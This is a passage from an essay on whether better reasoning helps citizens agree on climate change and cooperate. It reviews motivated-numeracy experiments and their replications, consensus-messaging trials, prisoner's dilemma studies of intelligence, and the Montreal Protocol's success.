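One weakness of the argument is that beliefs are private. The refinery worker could study the evidence, change his mind, keep quiet at work and vote as he thought right. Kahan and colleagues reply that people distort the evidence without noticing, partly to avoid the discomfort of disagreeing with their own side. That is plausible, but it is a psychological claim that does not follow from the payoffs alone. In 2012 the researchers called their interpretation provisional and asked for experiments to test it.

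### Skin cream and guns

*Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) reports one such test from July 2012, in which 1,750 US adults answered three trick questions like the one about the bat and the ball. Some then read that people who accept climate change do better on these questions, and others read that people who doubt it do better. Participants rated the questions a better measure of open-mindedness when they had read that their own side did better. This bias was strongest among the highest scorers. Conservatives and liberals scored about equally well.

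In the next and best-known experiment, Kahan, Peters and colleagues showed 1,111 US adults a small table of invented results (*Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, 2017). Everyone saw the same numbers, but some people read that the table came from a trial of a skin cream and others that it compared cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share where crime rose |
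|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with the ban | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Cities without the ban | 107 | 21 | 84% |

In this table, cities with the ban did better, because crime rose in a smaller share of them. A hurried reader compares 223 with 75 or with 107 and concludes that the ban made things worse. For other participants, the researchers swapped the two column headings, so the table showed the opposite.

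Fifty-nine per cent of all participants got the answer wrong. On the skin cream problem, numeracy helped everyone, and about three quarters of the most numerate tenth were right. On the gun ban problem, it helped mainly those whose political views fit the right answer. Highly numerate liberal Democrats usually worked out that the ban had reduced crime when the data showed this, but they were little better than less numerate liberal Democrats at seeing that it had increased crime. Conservative Republicans showed the reverse pattern.

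Among people with low numeracy, those who would welcome the right answer were 25 percentage points more likely to find it than those who would not. Among people with high numeracy, the difference was 45 points. Kahan and colleagues suggested that highly numerate people accept the quick answer if they like it and do the arithmetic only if they don't.

The increase from 25 to 45 points had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true increase could have been as small as 4 points. This is weak evidence for a general theory of why citizens disagree.

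### The experiment repeated

One attempt to repeat the result succeeded, with 504 Australian adults and a table about climate change. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand count six other attempts that failed and three that had mixed results. They class Persson, Andersson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, although other researchers have described it as a failure to replicate.

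Some of the failures still found political bias, but it was no stronger among more able people. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans data on immigration, and people read it to suit their outlook whether or not they were good with numbers. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, 1,114 Americans interpreted tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers.

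The original researchers objected that many of these studies used small samples of people who were easy to recruit and did not represent the country. To meet this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues checked with one of the original researchers, who agreed that their survey panel was representative enough. They then recruited 2,355 people, about twice as many as in the first study. They kept the same numbers in the table and added four other divisive topics: health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

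People showed a political bias, as they were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. A given rise in numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether the answer was welcome (11.1 points) or not (11.0 points). On gun control, the topic of the original study, the less numerate half of the participants showed a large bias and the more numerate half hardly any. This is the opposite of what Kahan had found, though that difference could be due to chance.

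The best test of the experiment therefore went against it. Ability did not make people more biased, but it didn't cure the bias either.

Researchers have found a similar pattern for climate policy outside the United States. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Appel (2024), in *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, showed people in Britain two invented studies, one in which stricter rules reduced carbon dioxide emissions and one in which they increased them. In samples of 556 and 1,198 people, those who favoured strict rules interpreted the data as more favourable to such rules. This tendency was no stronger or weaker among numerate people, but they were better at noticing that the two studies had opposite results.

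### Seventeen topics

Guns and the climate are unusual. Kahan and colleagues themselves noted that very few scientific facts become markers of group identity, and that Americans do not divide along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections. Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres studied a wider range of topics in *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, choosing 17 that people thought were politically divisive. They surveyed two groups of Americans, 691 and 1,018 people, and measured their reasoning with trick questions, a scale of openness to evidence and a test of whether they found randomly generated nonsense profound.

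For each topic and party, they then checked whether better reasoners were more likely to hold the view they classed as scientific. The table gives some of the correlations, with the smaller group first.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are safe | 0.37, 0.46 | 0.31, 0.48 |
| Genetically modified food is safe | 0.35, 0.31 | 0.23, 0.33 |
| Humans evolved | 0.14, 0.27 | 0.01, −0.15 |
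| Humans are warming the planet | 0.30, 0.40 | −0.04, −0.16 |

Across both parties and both groups, better reasoners were more likely to hold the scientific view in 40 of 68 cases, less likely in 6, and neither in the other 22. If people generally used their reasoning ability to defend their party's position, greater ability should push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions on many topics. It clearly did so on only three (evolution, the big bang and global warming), and only in the larger group.

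Climate change is one of the few topics on which reasoning ability does not bring Americans together. Among Democrats, better reasoners accept the science more often. Among Republicans, ability makes no difference or goes with slightly more doubt. Ability does bring Americans together on vaccines, so generalising from vaccines to climate change would be too hopeful, though it would be too pessimistic to assume that science as a whole resembles climate change.

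The survey has weaknesses. Nearly half of the larger group failed an attention check, but the researchers still included them. Some of the 17 views, such as those on the heritability of IQ, are also harder to classify as scientific or unscientific than views on vaccine safety.

### Reasoning from what one already believes

Republicans and Democrats who reason well could disagree about climate change even if neither group is protecting an identity. Someone who has heard for twenty years that the science is shaky, from sources that were right about other things, has some reason to distrust a new article that contradicts them. The better that person reasons, the more consistently they will judge the article against everything else they believe.

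Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, tested whether people use reasoning to defend their party's position. In two experiments, participants read short arguments for and against human-caused warming. Some had unlimited time, while others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots as they read. If people do reason this way, those with more time should have moved toward their party's position.

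Given more time, people moved toward what they already believed. Those who accepted human-caused warming agreed less with the arguments against it, and those who denied it agreed more. Among Republicans, believers and deniers moved in opposite directions, so party affiliation was not driving the change. Extra time did not change how people judged the arguments for human-caused warming, perhaps because they had heard most of them before.

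Bago and colleagues think people were probably trying to be accurate but started from bad information. They admit that their data cannot rule out that people were instead thinking up excuses for beliefs they wanted to keep. Party affiliation also affected people's judgements directly, whether or not they had time to think, and it may shape beliefs earlier by influencing which news channels people watch.

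If people reason to protect their identities, more facts are useless or harmful. If they instead reason sensibly from false premises, accurate information can help, although it has to accumulate over years. Asking deniers to think harder would make them more certain of their denial.

Reasoning well is also different from knowing how well one has interpreted the evidence. In *Contested science*, about 12 per cent of participants became more extreme in their original view after seeing mixed evidence on climate change. People who were better at judging when they had interpreted evidence correctly were less likely to do so. This ability may be more useful to a divided public than numeracy.

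### Knowing the science and saying so

People's survey answers may also differ from what they know. Kahan's *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* illustrates this with a standard question about evolution, which asks whether humans developed from earlier species of animals. Among Americans with average science comprehension, about 80 per cent of the less religious say yes, compared with about 30 per cent of the more religious. Among religious people in the top 1 per cent for comprehension, only about 23 per cent say yes.

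The gap disappears when the question begins with "according to the theory of evolution". Religious people know what the theory says as well as anyone else, and the first version of the question was measuring their religious identity. Kahan argues that climate change is similar, and that Americans with different values disagree little about what climate scientists have concluded.

If he is right, telling people what scientists think will achieve little, because they already know it. But the comparison cannot be complete, because many people underestimate how far climate scientists agree, and they correct their estimate when told the figure.

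### What the evidence favours

People in this debate often confuse three claims. The first is that reasoning ability polarises, driving people with opposed values further apart. The second, which is weaker, is that ability fails to unite them, so clever people disagree as much as others do. The third is that ability improves people's beliefs on most topics but helps less, or not at all, on the few that have become political.

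The evidence that greater reasoning ability polarises citizens is now thin. Several surveys show that more able Americans are somewhat further apart on climate change. But the experiment meant to show that ability causes this divide did not hold up in its largest and most careful repetition. In a US national study published in 2022, Fischer, Huff and Said found no evidence that science literacy drives motivated reasoning about climate change.

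Outside the United States, the left-right divide over climate change may not widen with education. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* covers Australia, Israel and six European countries. The gap between left and right was no wider among people with a university degree than among those without one. Education also raised belief in human-caused warming by only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. However, a degree is a crude measure of reasoning ability, and the study leaves out the United States, where the two parties are exceptionally divided over the climate.

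In the same study, left and right were 1.3 points apart among politicians but only 0.6 among citizens. Politicians were also more educated, with 77 per cent holding a degree compared with 23 per cent of citizens. But education did not widen the gap, so the job is the more likely cause. People with strong views go into politics, and parties reward loyalty.

The claim that ability fails to unite people is much better supported on climate change. In the American studies, values or party divide people at every level of ability, and in the eight countries, left and right stay apart at both levels of education. The claim that ability helps on most topics but less on politicised ones fits nearly all the evidence, including the 17 topics and the different results for skin cream and guns. It also explains why researchers who studied only the climate, evolution or gun control reached such gloomy conclusions.

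Not all researchers accept this. *From political to democratic sophistication*, a review published in 2025, still treats politically sophisticated people as especially prone to motivated reasoning. Knowing a lot about politics is different from being good with numbers, and it usually comes with strong loyalties, so both findings could be true. *Pro‐Science Beliefs*, also from 2025, pooled two studies of just under 1,000 people. Analytic thinking was associated with acceptance of science only among those who thought it important to be rational. The effect was small, but it suggests that reasoning ability helps people who want to use it to find out what is true.

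Stanovich took disagreement among able people as a sign that they want different things. But that disagreement is at least as consistent with people wanting similar things and having learned to trust different sources.

### What facts and lessons achieve

The simplest way to test the information-deficit view is to give people the information. Researchers have most often done this with a single fact, that about 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. The researchers hope that people who learn of this consensus will believe in human-caused warming, then worry about it, then support policies against it.

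In a study published in 2024, Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested a message about scientific agreement on climate change with 10,527 people in 27 countries. They measured its effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. The message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by about 0.47, enough to move someone from the middle of 100 people, ranked from lowest to highest, to about 68th place. Belief that climate change is happening and that humans cause it rose by 0.06 to 0.10, a move to about 53rd or 54th. Worry rose by about 0.05, which could be chance. The message did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that most scientists consider climate change a crisis did not make the message work better.

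The effect shrinks at each step because each step is only weakly linked to the next. In the eight-country study, citizens whose belief in human-caused warming was one standard deviation stronger were about 0.22 to 0.25 standard deviations more supportive of more expensive air tickets or subsidies for electric cars. If that link is causal, raising belief by 0.10 standard deviations would raise support by about 0.02. The 27-country trial had a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so it could not have detected a gain that small. Such a gain would also not change many votes.

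The link for air tickets was about twice as strong among politicians as among voters, at 0.48. A politician who came to accept the science would therefore probably change position on that policy more than a voter would, and would also have far more influence on the result.

The trial also counts against the idea that facts drive people apart. The message had a larger effect on people who leaned right, distrusted climate scientists or had underestimated the consensus, the groups with the most to learn.

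Other short messages do not achieve much more. Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested eleven, including one on the consensus, on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. Describing the effects of climate change as close to home strengthened beliefs the most, by 2.3 per cent. Having people write a letter to a child who would read it in the future raised policy support the most, by 2.6 per cent. None of the eleven got people to put more effort into a dull task that paid for real trees, and several reduced that effort, perhaps because participants had already spent time on the message.

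All these treatments last a few minutes, so they are a weak test of what knowledge can do. A conversation with a teacher, a friend or a chatbot can answer a person's particular doubts, and schooling lasts longer still. Noam Angrist and colleagues compared Europeans whom a law required to stay in school longer with those just too old for it to apply. They estimated that an extra year of schooling strengthened people's beliefs about the climate and their support for most of the climate policies they were asked about, and raised voting for green parties by about a third. Green parties start from a small share of the vote, so this adds only a few percentage points, but it is much more than any message has achieved. The extra year taught pupils much besides climate science and affected their later jobs and incomes, so the gain may not come from knowledge.

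The evidence on climate lessons is thinner. In a two-year experiment with about 240 schoolchildren in North Carolina, most took a course on climate change that had them interview their parents. Concern rose more among their parents than among the other children's parents, and it rose most among conservatives. Those parents heard about the climate from their own children, whom they had no reason to suspect of serving the other political side.

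Kahan expected the messenger to matter in this way. He recommended that scientists speak through people from many different communities and describe remedies that do not offend any group's values. He summed this up as "We need better meanings." Bago and colleagues, who reject much of his theory, also cite evidence that Republican voters respond more to facts about climate change when Republican leaders deliver them. A Republican leader who does so risks losing friends, as the refinery worker feared, and also losing an election.

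## Whether better reasoners cooperate more

Even if better reasoning led citizens to agree about the climate, they and their governments would still have to decide whether to do their part. Economists study that decision with the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player version of the game with the pot. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table shows what one player earns, using the point values from several experiments on intelligence.

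| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 48 | 12 |
| Player defects | 50 | 25 |

A player who will never meet the partner again and cares only about points should defect, because that earns 2 points more if the partner cooperates and 13 more if the partner defects. If both players reason this way, they get 25 points each instead of the 48 they would get by both cooperating.

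### Players who know they think alike

Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist, rejected this conclusion in his *Scientific American* column in 1983. He argued that if both players are perfectly rational and face the same choice, they must reach the same answer. Both would then get either 48 points or 25, so both should cooperate. He called this way of thinking superrationality.

Hofstadter tried the idea on 20 friends, who each chose once whether to cooperate or defect with all 19 others. In each pair, both earned 3 dollars if they cooperated and 1 dollar if they defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 5 dollars and the cooperator nothing. Fourteen friends defected and earned 43 dollars each, while the six who cooperated earned 15 each. If everybody had cooperated, each would have earned 57.

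Most game theorists object that one player's choice does not cause the other's. Thinking alike is a reason to expect the same choice, but defecting still earns 2 or 13 points more, depending on what the partner does. Even someone who accepts Hofstadter's reasoning can expect to score more by cooperating only if they are more than 62 per cent sure, with the points in the table, that the partner will make the same choice. That is a lot to assume about a stranger, and even more about governments with different populations, industries and voters.

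### When the same players meet again

Defecting can be a mistake for a selfish player if the game repeats. Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability δ. Economists call δ the discount factor, and it is also lower for people who care less about the future. Suppose also that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good.

Defecting against such a partner gains 2 points now but loses 23 points, the difference between 48 and 25, in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating pays at least as well when

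2 ≤ 23 × δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 2/25 = 0.08.

In general, δ must be at least the gain from defecting once divided by the difference between what a player earns by defecting against a cooperator and what each player earns when both defect. If defecting against a cooperator earned 70 points instead of 50, the threshold would be 22/45, or 0.49. In the ten-player game with a pot, the threshold is 80/180, or 0.44.

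Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but not certain. A player who starts by cooperating loses 13 points against a partner who always defects, so a sensible player also has to guess what kind of partner they have.

| Chance of another round | Total from cooperating with a cooperator | Total from defecting on a cooperator | How sure a player must be that the partner will cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
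| 75% | 192 | 125 | 16% |
| 50% | 96 | 75 | 38% |
| 5% | 50.5 | 51.3 | cooperating never pays |

Repetition therefore turns a collective action problem into a coordination problem, if people care enough about the future. Better reasoners are more likely to notice that cooperation can benefit them, but they are no better at telling whether a stranger has noticed it too.

### Groups sorted by test score

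The economist Garett Jones found in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (2008) that students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the US admissions test. He drew on 36 studies of repeated games at American universities between 1959 and 2003, according to the blog post *Trump, Paris, and the repeated prisoners' dilemma* (2017). But universities with high scores also differ in wealth, prestige and perhaps how much their students feel they belong together.

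Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, avoided that problem by comparing students at a single British university. In the experiments on intelligence, students took a pattern-completion test. Two days later, the researchers put higher and lower scorers in separate sessions without explaining the grouping. Everyone then played the game in the first table with a series of anonymous partners. After each round, there was a 75 per cent chance of another.

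At first, high and low scorers cooperated about equally often. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent among the high scorers and stayed at about 40 per cent among the low scorers. The two groups gave similar answers when asked whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, so the high scorers were apparently not kinder.

Low scorers defected more often than high scorers just after both players had cooperated. This earned them 2 extra points but provoked retaliation. Proto and colleagues compare it to forgetting to apply a rule one knows well. In a game where defecting brought no gain even in the short run, both groups soon settled into lasting cooperation. When the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, high scorers mostly failed to cooperate too, although the condition on δ still held.

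People of different abilities normally live and work together, so Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos also tested mixed groups. In *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), 214 people in Heidelberg played either with others of similar ability or in mixed sessions. In the first 20 games, low scorers playing among themselves cooperated about 22 per cent less often than people in mixed sessions. Low scorers in mixed sessions learned to cooperate faster and earned more.

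In mixed groups, high scorers earned somewhat less than when they played only with each other, and they were less likely to cooperate again after a partner defected. This makes sense if partners often make mistakes, since continuing to trust an unreliable partner lowers earnings. Cooperation was still higher overall in the mixed sessions than in the separated ones.

The main findings have held up in *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025), which repeated the study with enough participants to have a 99 per cent chance of detecting effects of the original size. As before, more intelligent players made fewer errors and were more likely to be conditional cooperators, but were no more likely to cooperate in the first round.

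Intelligence is only one part of better reasoning. In *Rationality and Cooperation*, Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026) sorted 256 people in Nottingham by a measure of rationality. Each person made 25 choices about how to split points between two accounts, knowing that only one account, picked at random, would pay out. People scored high if their choices could all follow from one stable set of preferences, and low if their choices contradicted each other. The score measures consistency, which is part of instrumental rationality, but not whether a person's goals are generous.

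Cooperation approached 80 per cent among the most consistent quarter of players and reached about 50 per cent among the rest. By the second half of the session, the most consistent players failed to carry out their own apparent strategy in 2.4 per cent of decisions, compared with 8.5 per cent for the others. Scores on the rationality and intelligence tests were only mildly related, as Stanovich would expect. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues argue that intelligence helps players keep track of where they are in a strategy, while rationality helps them stick to it.

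Ability matters less when players do not have to carry out their own strategies. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) used data on 394 students at Purdue University in Indiana. Before each repeated game, the students chose one of ten complete plans, which a computer then followed. More able students thought further ahead about what others would choose, but they did not cooperate more. The students also did not have to invent a plan themselves. A government that writes its climate policy into law is in some ways like these students, so making fewer mistakes in carrying out a strategy may be less of an advantage in diplomacy than in experiments where players choose an action every round.

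### When there is no next time

Theory predicts that people with higher reasoning ability should cooperate less in one-off games, and they often do. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2017), in *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, tested 162 Spanish students, sorted by reasoning ability and by how much money they gave a stranger. The students first played ten one-off games with different partners, then three games of ten rounds, each with one partner.

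Better reasoners cooperated less in the one-off games and more in the first repeated game. The difference had faded by the later repeated games, because nearly everyone had learned that cooperating was to their advantage. If the selfish players had followed strict logic, they would have defected in every round. They knew which round was the last, so they had no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. The better reasoners did not follow that argument all the way, which left both them and their partners better off.

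Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini also found, among 701 British adults, that better reasoners defected more in one-off games. Participants played against choices other people had made in earlier experiments, so cooperating could not benefit anyone else. Defecting was therefore the right answer, and better reasoners learned this faster. In the fourth of five games, a player one standard deviation above average on the pattern test was 9.5 percentage points more likely to defect than an average player.

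*Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports that more intelligent people cooperate less when the game is played only once. But Stephen Burks and colleagues found more cooperation among abler players in a study of about 1,000 trainee truck drivers in the United States. In a game where one player moved first, drivers with stronger cognitive skills sent their partners more money, although a selfish player who expected a selfish partner would have sent nothing. When they moved second, they rewarded generosity more and gave less to ungenerous partners. They also predicted other people's choices more accurately, which may be why they profited from trusting their partners.

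Some people cooperate in one-off games because they don't understand them. In a 1995 experiment by James Andreoni, described in *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19* (2020), about 75 per cent of participants cooperated on average. He attributed about half of this cooperation to kindness and half to confusion about the payoffs. Teaching people how such a game works could therefore remove up to half of the cooperation without making anyone less kind.

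### Whether thinking makes people selfish

In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued in *Nature* that people's first impulse is to cooperate, because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life. They also argued that reflection makes people more selfish when cooperating would not benefit them. If so, encouraging people to think harder could lead them to contribute less to public goods.

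In one of their laboratory experiments, groups of four strangers played a game like the one with the pot. Some players had to decide within ten seconds, while others had to wait at least ten seconds. Among those who followed the instructions, the hurried players gave about 15 percentage points more of their money than those who waited.

In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the experiment under a plan published in advance. About two thirds of the players told to hurry took too long. The hurried players again gave about 10 points more when the researchers dropped everyone who had broken the time limits, as the 2012 analysis had done, but the difference disappeared when they kept everyone. People who manage to answer in ten seconds may differ from those who cannot, for example by having already decided to give, so dropping the slow ones can make hurrying appear to increase giving.

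Rand pooled 67 studies and found that relying on intuition raised cooperation in games whose players would not interact again. A 2020 review of 82 experiments by Amanda Kvarven and colleagues found a much smaller effect, and no detectable effect once six experiments that urged people to follow their emotions were excluded. The evidence is therefore too weak to show that thinking makes people less cooperative, and it doesn't suggest that thinking makes them more cooperative either.

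### Voting for a tax that makes cooperation pay

Governments can also change people's incentives, for example by taxing pollution. Voters see the cost of such a tax at once, but the benefit depends on how other people respond to it. Nunnari, Proto and Rustichini (2024) tested whether people with higher cognitive ability are better at predicting that response in *Cognitive Abilities and the Demand for Bad Policy*.

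After playing the one-off games, the 701 participants chose between an untaxed game and one with a tax of 1 point on cooperating and 4 points on defecting. The table shows the player's points in each game.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| No tax, player cooperates | 9 | 3 |
| No tax, player defects | 11 | 5 |
| Tax, player cooperates | 8 | 2 |
| Tax, player defects | 7 | 1 |

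Every payoff is lower with the tax, so someone who expects people to behave as before will reject it. But with the tax, cooperating always earns more than defecting. Two selfish players who understand this earn 8 points each instead of the 5 they would get without the tax.

Participants made the choice twice, once with a partner who had solved 15 of the 18 puzzles in the pattern test and once with a partner who had solved 3. Each standard deviation of a participant's own ability made them about 6 percentage points more likely to choose the tax with the able partner, but made no difference with the weak one. Participants had to understand the tax and also trust their partner to understand it.

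That caution was justified. Weak partners cooperated in about 57 per cent of the untaxed games and able partners in about 26 per cent, so the weak ones were profitable to exploit. Against a weak partner, defecting without a tax earned 8.39 points on average, compared with 7.22 for choosing the tax and cooperating. Against an able partner, choosing the tax and cooperating earned more, 8.00 points compared with 6.58. Someone who votes against such a tax may therefore understand it very well and prefer a world where others are still naively generous.

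People with the lowest ability scores chose the tax more often than those in the middle, perhaps because they chose almost at random. Only the top fifth chose it clearly more often with an able partner than with a weak one. Graduates also responded more to their partner's ability than people with only secondary schooling did, even when their test scores were equal, which suggests that education can teach some of this foresight.

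A real carbon tax differs from this game in two ways that matter to voters. A government can return the revenue, which disappeared in the experiment, and no single voter can decide whether to adopt the tax. French respondents correctly estimated how drivers would react to higher fuel prices and still opposed the tax. Better foresight would help only those who reject a tax because they do not expect it to change anybody's behaviour.

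### From students to nations

Jones extended his argument from students to whole countries in *Economist Says Higher-IQ People are Nicer and More Cooperative*. He argues that people with higher IQs are more patient and perceptive, and so better at seeing the long-run rewards of cooperating. A nation with a higher average IQ should then find it easier to keep political bargains, build honest institutions and grow rich. On this view, people benefit more from a high average IQ in their country than from a high IQ of their own.

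Jones and W. Joel Schneider found a correlation of 0.8 between a country's average IQ and the logarithm of its income per person, according to the economics website Econlib. They estimated that, in the long run, one extra IQ point goes with about 6 per cent more output per person. If higher IQ caused the higher output, a country 15 points ahead of another would end up about 2.4 times as rich.

The data are poor, however. Much of this research relies on national IQ scores compiled by Tatu Vanhanen and Richard Lynn, a British psychologist known for his racial theories of intelligence. Their 2002 collection covered 185 countries but had test results for only 81, and they estimated the rest from neighbouring or similar countries. Some of the samples were small or unrepresentative. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010 and put the average IQ in sub-Saharan Africa at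 about 80, compared with Lynn's estimate of about 70.

The causation is also unclear. Wealth pays for schools, food and medicine, which raise test scores, and scores within countries rose by about 30 points over the twentieth century as living conditions improved. Good government could raise both incomes and scores. The laboratory results avoid some of these problems, and the Heidelberg study supports Jones's idea that it matters whom people interact with. But about 13 people playing under identical rules for at most 45 minutes are very different from a country with parties, regions and a history.

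Test scores also explain little about which countries cooperate on the climate. Japanese pupils do much better than Swedish ones in international mathematics tests, yet Sweden's average carbon price in 2020 was about 35 times Japan's. A comparison of two countries is weak evidence, but the size of the difference suggests that something other than ability drives climate policy.

### Why the climate is a harder test

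Reasoning ability helped cooperation most in the laboratory when the same two people met repeatedly and saw exactly what the other had done. Governments also meet repeatedly, but they cannot always see each other's emissions clearly or quickly, so a defector may go unnoticed and keep the gains for longer.

In the game with ten players, suppose each round lasts a year and the others notice a defection only after five years. The defector then earns 280 euros a year instead of 200 for five years before cooperation ends. To sustain cooperation, δ must be at least 0.85 instead of 0.44. Better reasoners would realise sooner that hidden cheating is profitable, so better reasoning without better monitoring could reduce cooperation.

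However, better information about other people does not always increase cooperation. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players each other's test scores and found that this reduced cooperation, because higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less. People do have a reason to behave well when others can see their actions.

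Errors do more damage in larger groups. If every player errs in 2.4 per cent of decisions, as the most consistent players in Nottingham did, two players get through a round without an error 95 per cent of the time, ten players 78 per cent of the time, and 200 players less than 1 per cent of the time. At the other players' error rate of 8.5 per cent, ten players manage it only 41 per cent of the time. A large group that stops cooperating at the first defection will therefore fail almost immediately, however able its members are. It needs more forgiving rules, or punishments aimed only at the offender.

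Larger groups do not necessarily give less when each giver's own return stays the same. In 1994 Mark Isaac, James Walker and Arlington Williams found that groups of 40 and 100 gave at least as much as groups of 4 and 10. But a small country's return on its own emissions cuts is far smaller than any return in those experiments.

Better reasoning also helps people pursue whatever goals they have. Gill and Rosokha describe a 2026 study by Han and colleagues in which petrol station managers with greater cognitive skills set higher prices. The researchers attribute this to abler managers foreseeing that rivals will respond to a price cut with one of their own. The same foresight sustains cooperation in the repeated game, but here it benefits sellers at drivers' expense. It could also help coal companies share the cost of a campaign against a carbon price.

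## How knowledge can reduce the need for cooperation

In most of the experiments so far, better reasoning changed how people played a game but not the payoffs. Knowledge can also change the payoffs. If an invention makes clean power cheaper than coal power, a selfish country will build it without a treaty, even if its government does not trust other governments and its voters do not believe in climate change. This is the strongest argument against the claim that cooperation is the bottleneck.

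### When the clean option costs less

If the world gains 200 dollars from each tonne of emissions cut, China and India, acting selfishly, would each pay at most about 35 dollars to cut a tonne, the United States 8.50 dollars, Japan 3.20 dollars and Sweden 26 cents. The table shows which of these five countries would choose a clean option at different costs.

| Extra cost of the clean option, per tonne avoided | Selfish countries that choose it |
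|---|---|
| $50 | None |
| $20 | China, India |
| $5 | China, India, United States |
| $1 | China, India, United States, Japan |
| $0.10 | All five |
| Less than nothing | Every country, whatever its size |

Better climate science can slightly raise the extra amount a country will pay for a clean technology, whereas an invention lowers the extra cost. Once the clean technology is cheaper than the polluting one, free riding no longer matters for that technology, because a country would save money by choosing it even if warming did no harm.

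### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Two years later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Rich countries later agreed to stop using them almost entirely by 1996.

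Some countries stood to gain from cutting ozone-depleting chemicals even if they acted alone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1987 that the cuts required by the Montreal treaty would cost the United States 21 billion dollars. Americans would gain 1,363 billion even if no other country made the same cuts, mainly because fewer of them would die of skin cancer. These figures depend heavily on how the agency valued a life, but the cuts would have been worthwhile even if it had overstated the gain sixtyfold. Sunstein (2019), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, agrees that acting alone made sense for some countries, including the United States. The same calculation gave a very different result for greenhouse gases, which helps to explain why the country embraced the Montreal treaty but not the Kyoto one.

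Political will mattered too. According to Roger Pielke Jr.'s Blog (2012), which draws on the memoirs of the chief US negotiator, scientists and officials pushed for international controls despite resistance from the White House. Congress had also regulated some uses of CFCs in 1977, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

The treaty helped bring about the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, stopped looking for replacements around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed in 1986, when it seemed likely. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that the treaty assured chemical companies that the market for replacements would grow. The treaty also banned members from trading CFCs, and products that used them, with countries that had not joined.

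Suppose there are 100 equal countries, and the ban stops members from trading these goods with non-members. Before counting lost trade, joining costs each country 30 more than it gains, and trade in these goods is worth 0.5 with each partner. When 70 countries are members, an outsider loses 35 in trade. Joining would cost it 44.5, which is the 30 plus 14.5 in lost trade with the 29 countries still outside, so it stays out. When 80 are members, staying out costs 40 and joining costs 39.5, so it joins, and each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. If substitutes cut the cost of joining from 30 to 5, the tipping point falls from 80 members to 55.

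Knowledge therefore made the treaty easier to start, but did not replace it. Substitutes alone would not have stopped CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty, but the ban stops it in a model by Barrett, presented in lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021). Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, warn that linking trade to a public good creates a coordination problem at best, so countries can still get stuck below the tipping point. Rich countries set up a fund in 1990 to cover poorer countries' extra costs and bring them into the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

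Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. CFCs also warm the planet, and according to *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009), the Montreal Protocol has done more to cut greenhouse gases than the Kyoto Protocol did.

The Montreal Protocol worked much less well for methyl bromide, a gas that farmers use to kill pests in soil, than for CFCs. *Critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) contrasts the elimination of almost 95 per cent of CFC use with the delays over methyl bromide. Strawberry growers in California said that the alternatives were worse, and the United States obtained exemptions for them for years after the deadline. The treaty's rules and trade measures were the same in both cases, so the difference probably lay in the substitutes and in how strongly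 users resisted the phase-out.

### Smallpox

In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) began its final campaign against smallpox, the disease infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year and killed about 2 million. A vaccine had existed since 1796, but heat soon spoiled it. In the 1950s the British scientist Leslie Collier found a way to freeze-dry the vaccine in large quantities so that it kept for weeks in the tropics. In the 1960s a forked needle cut the dose to a quarter and made vaccinating easy to learn.

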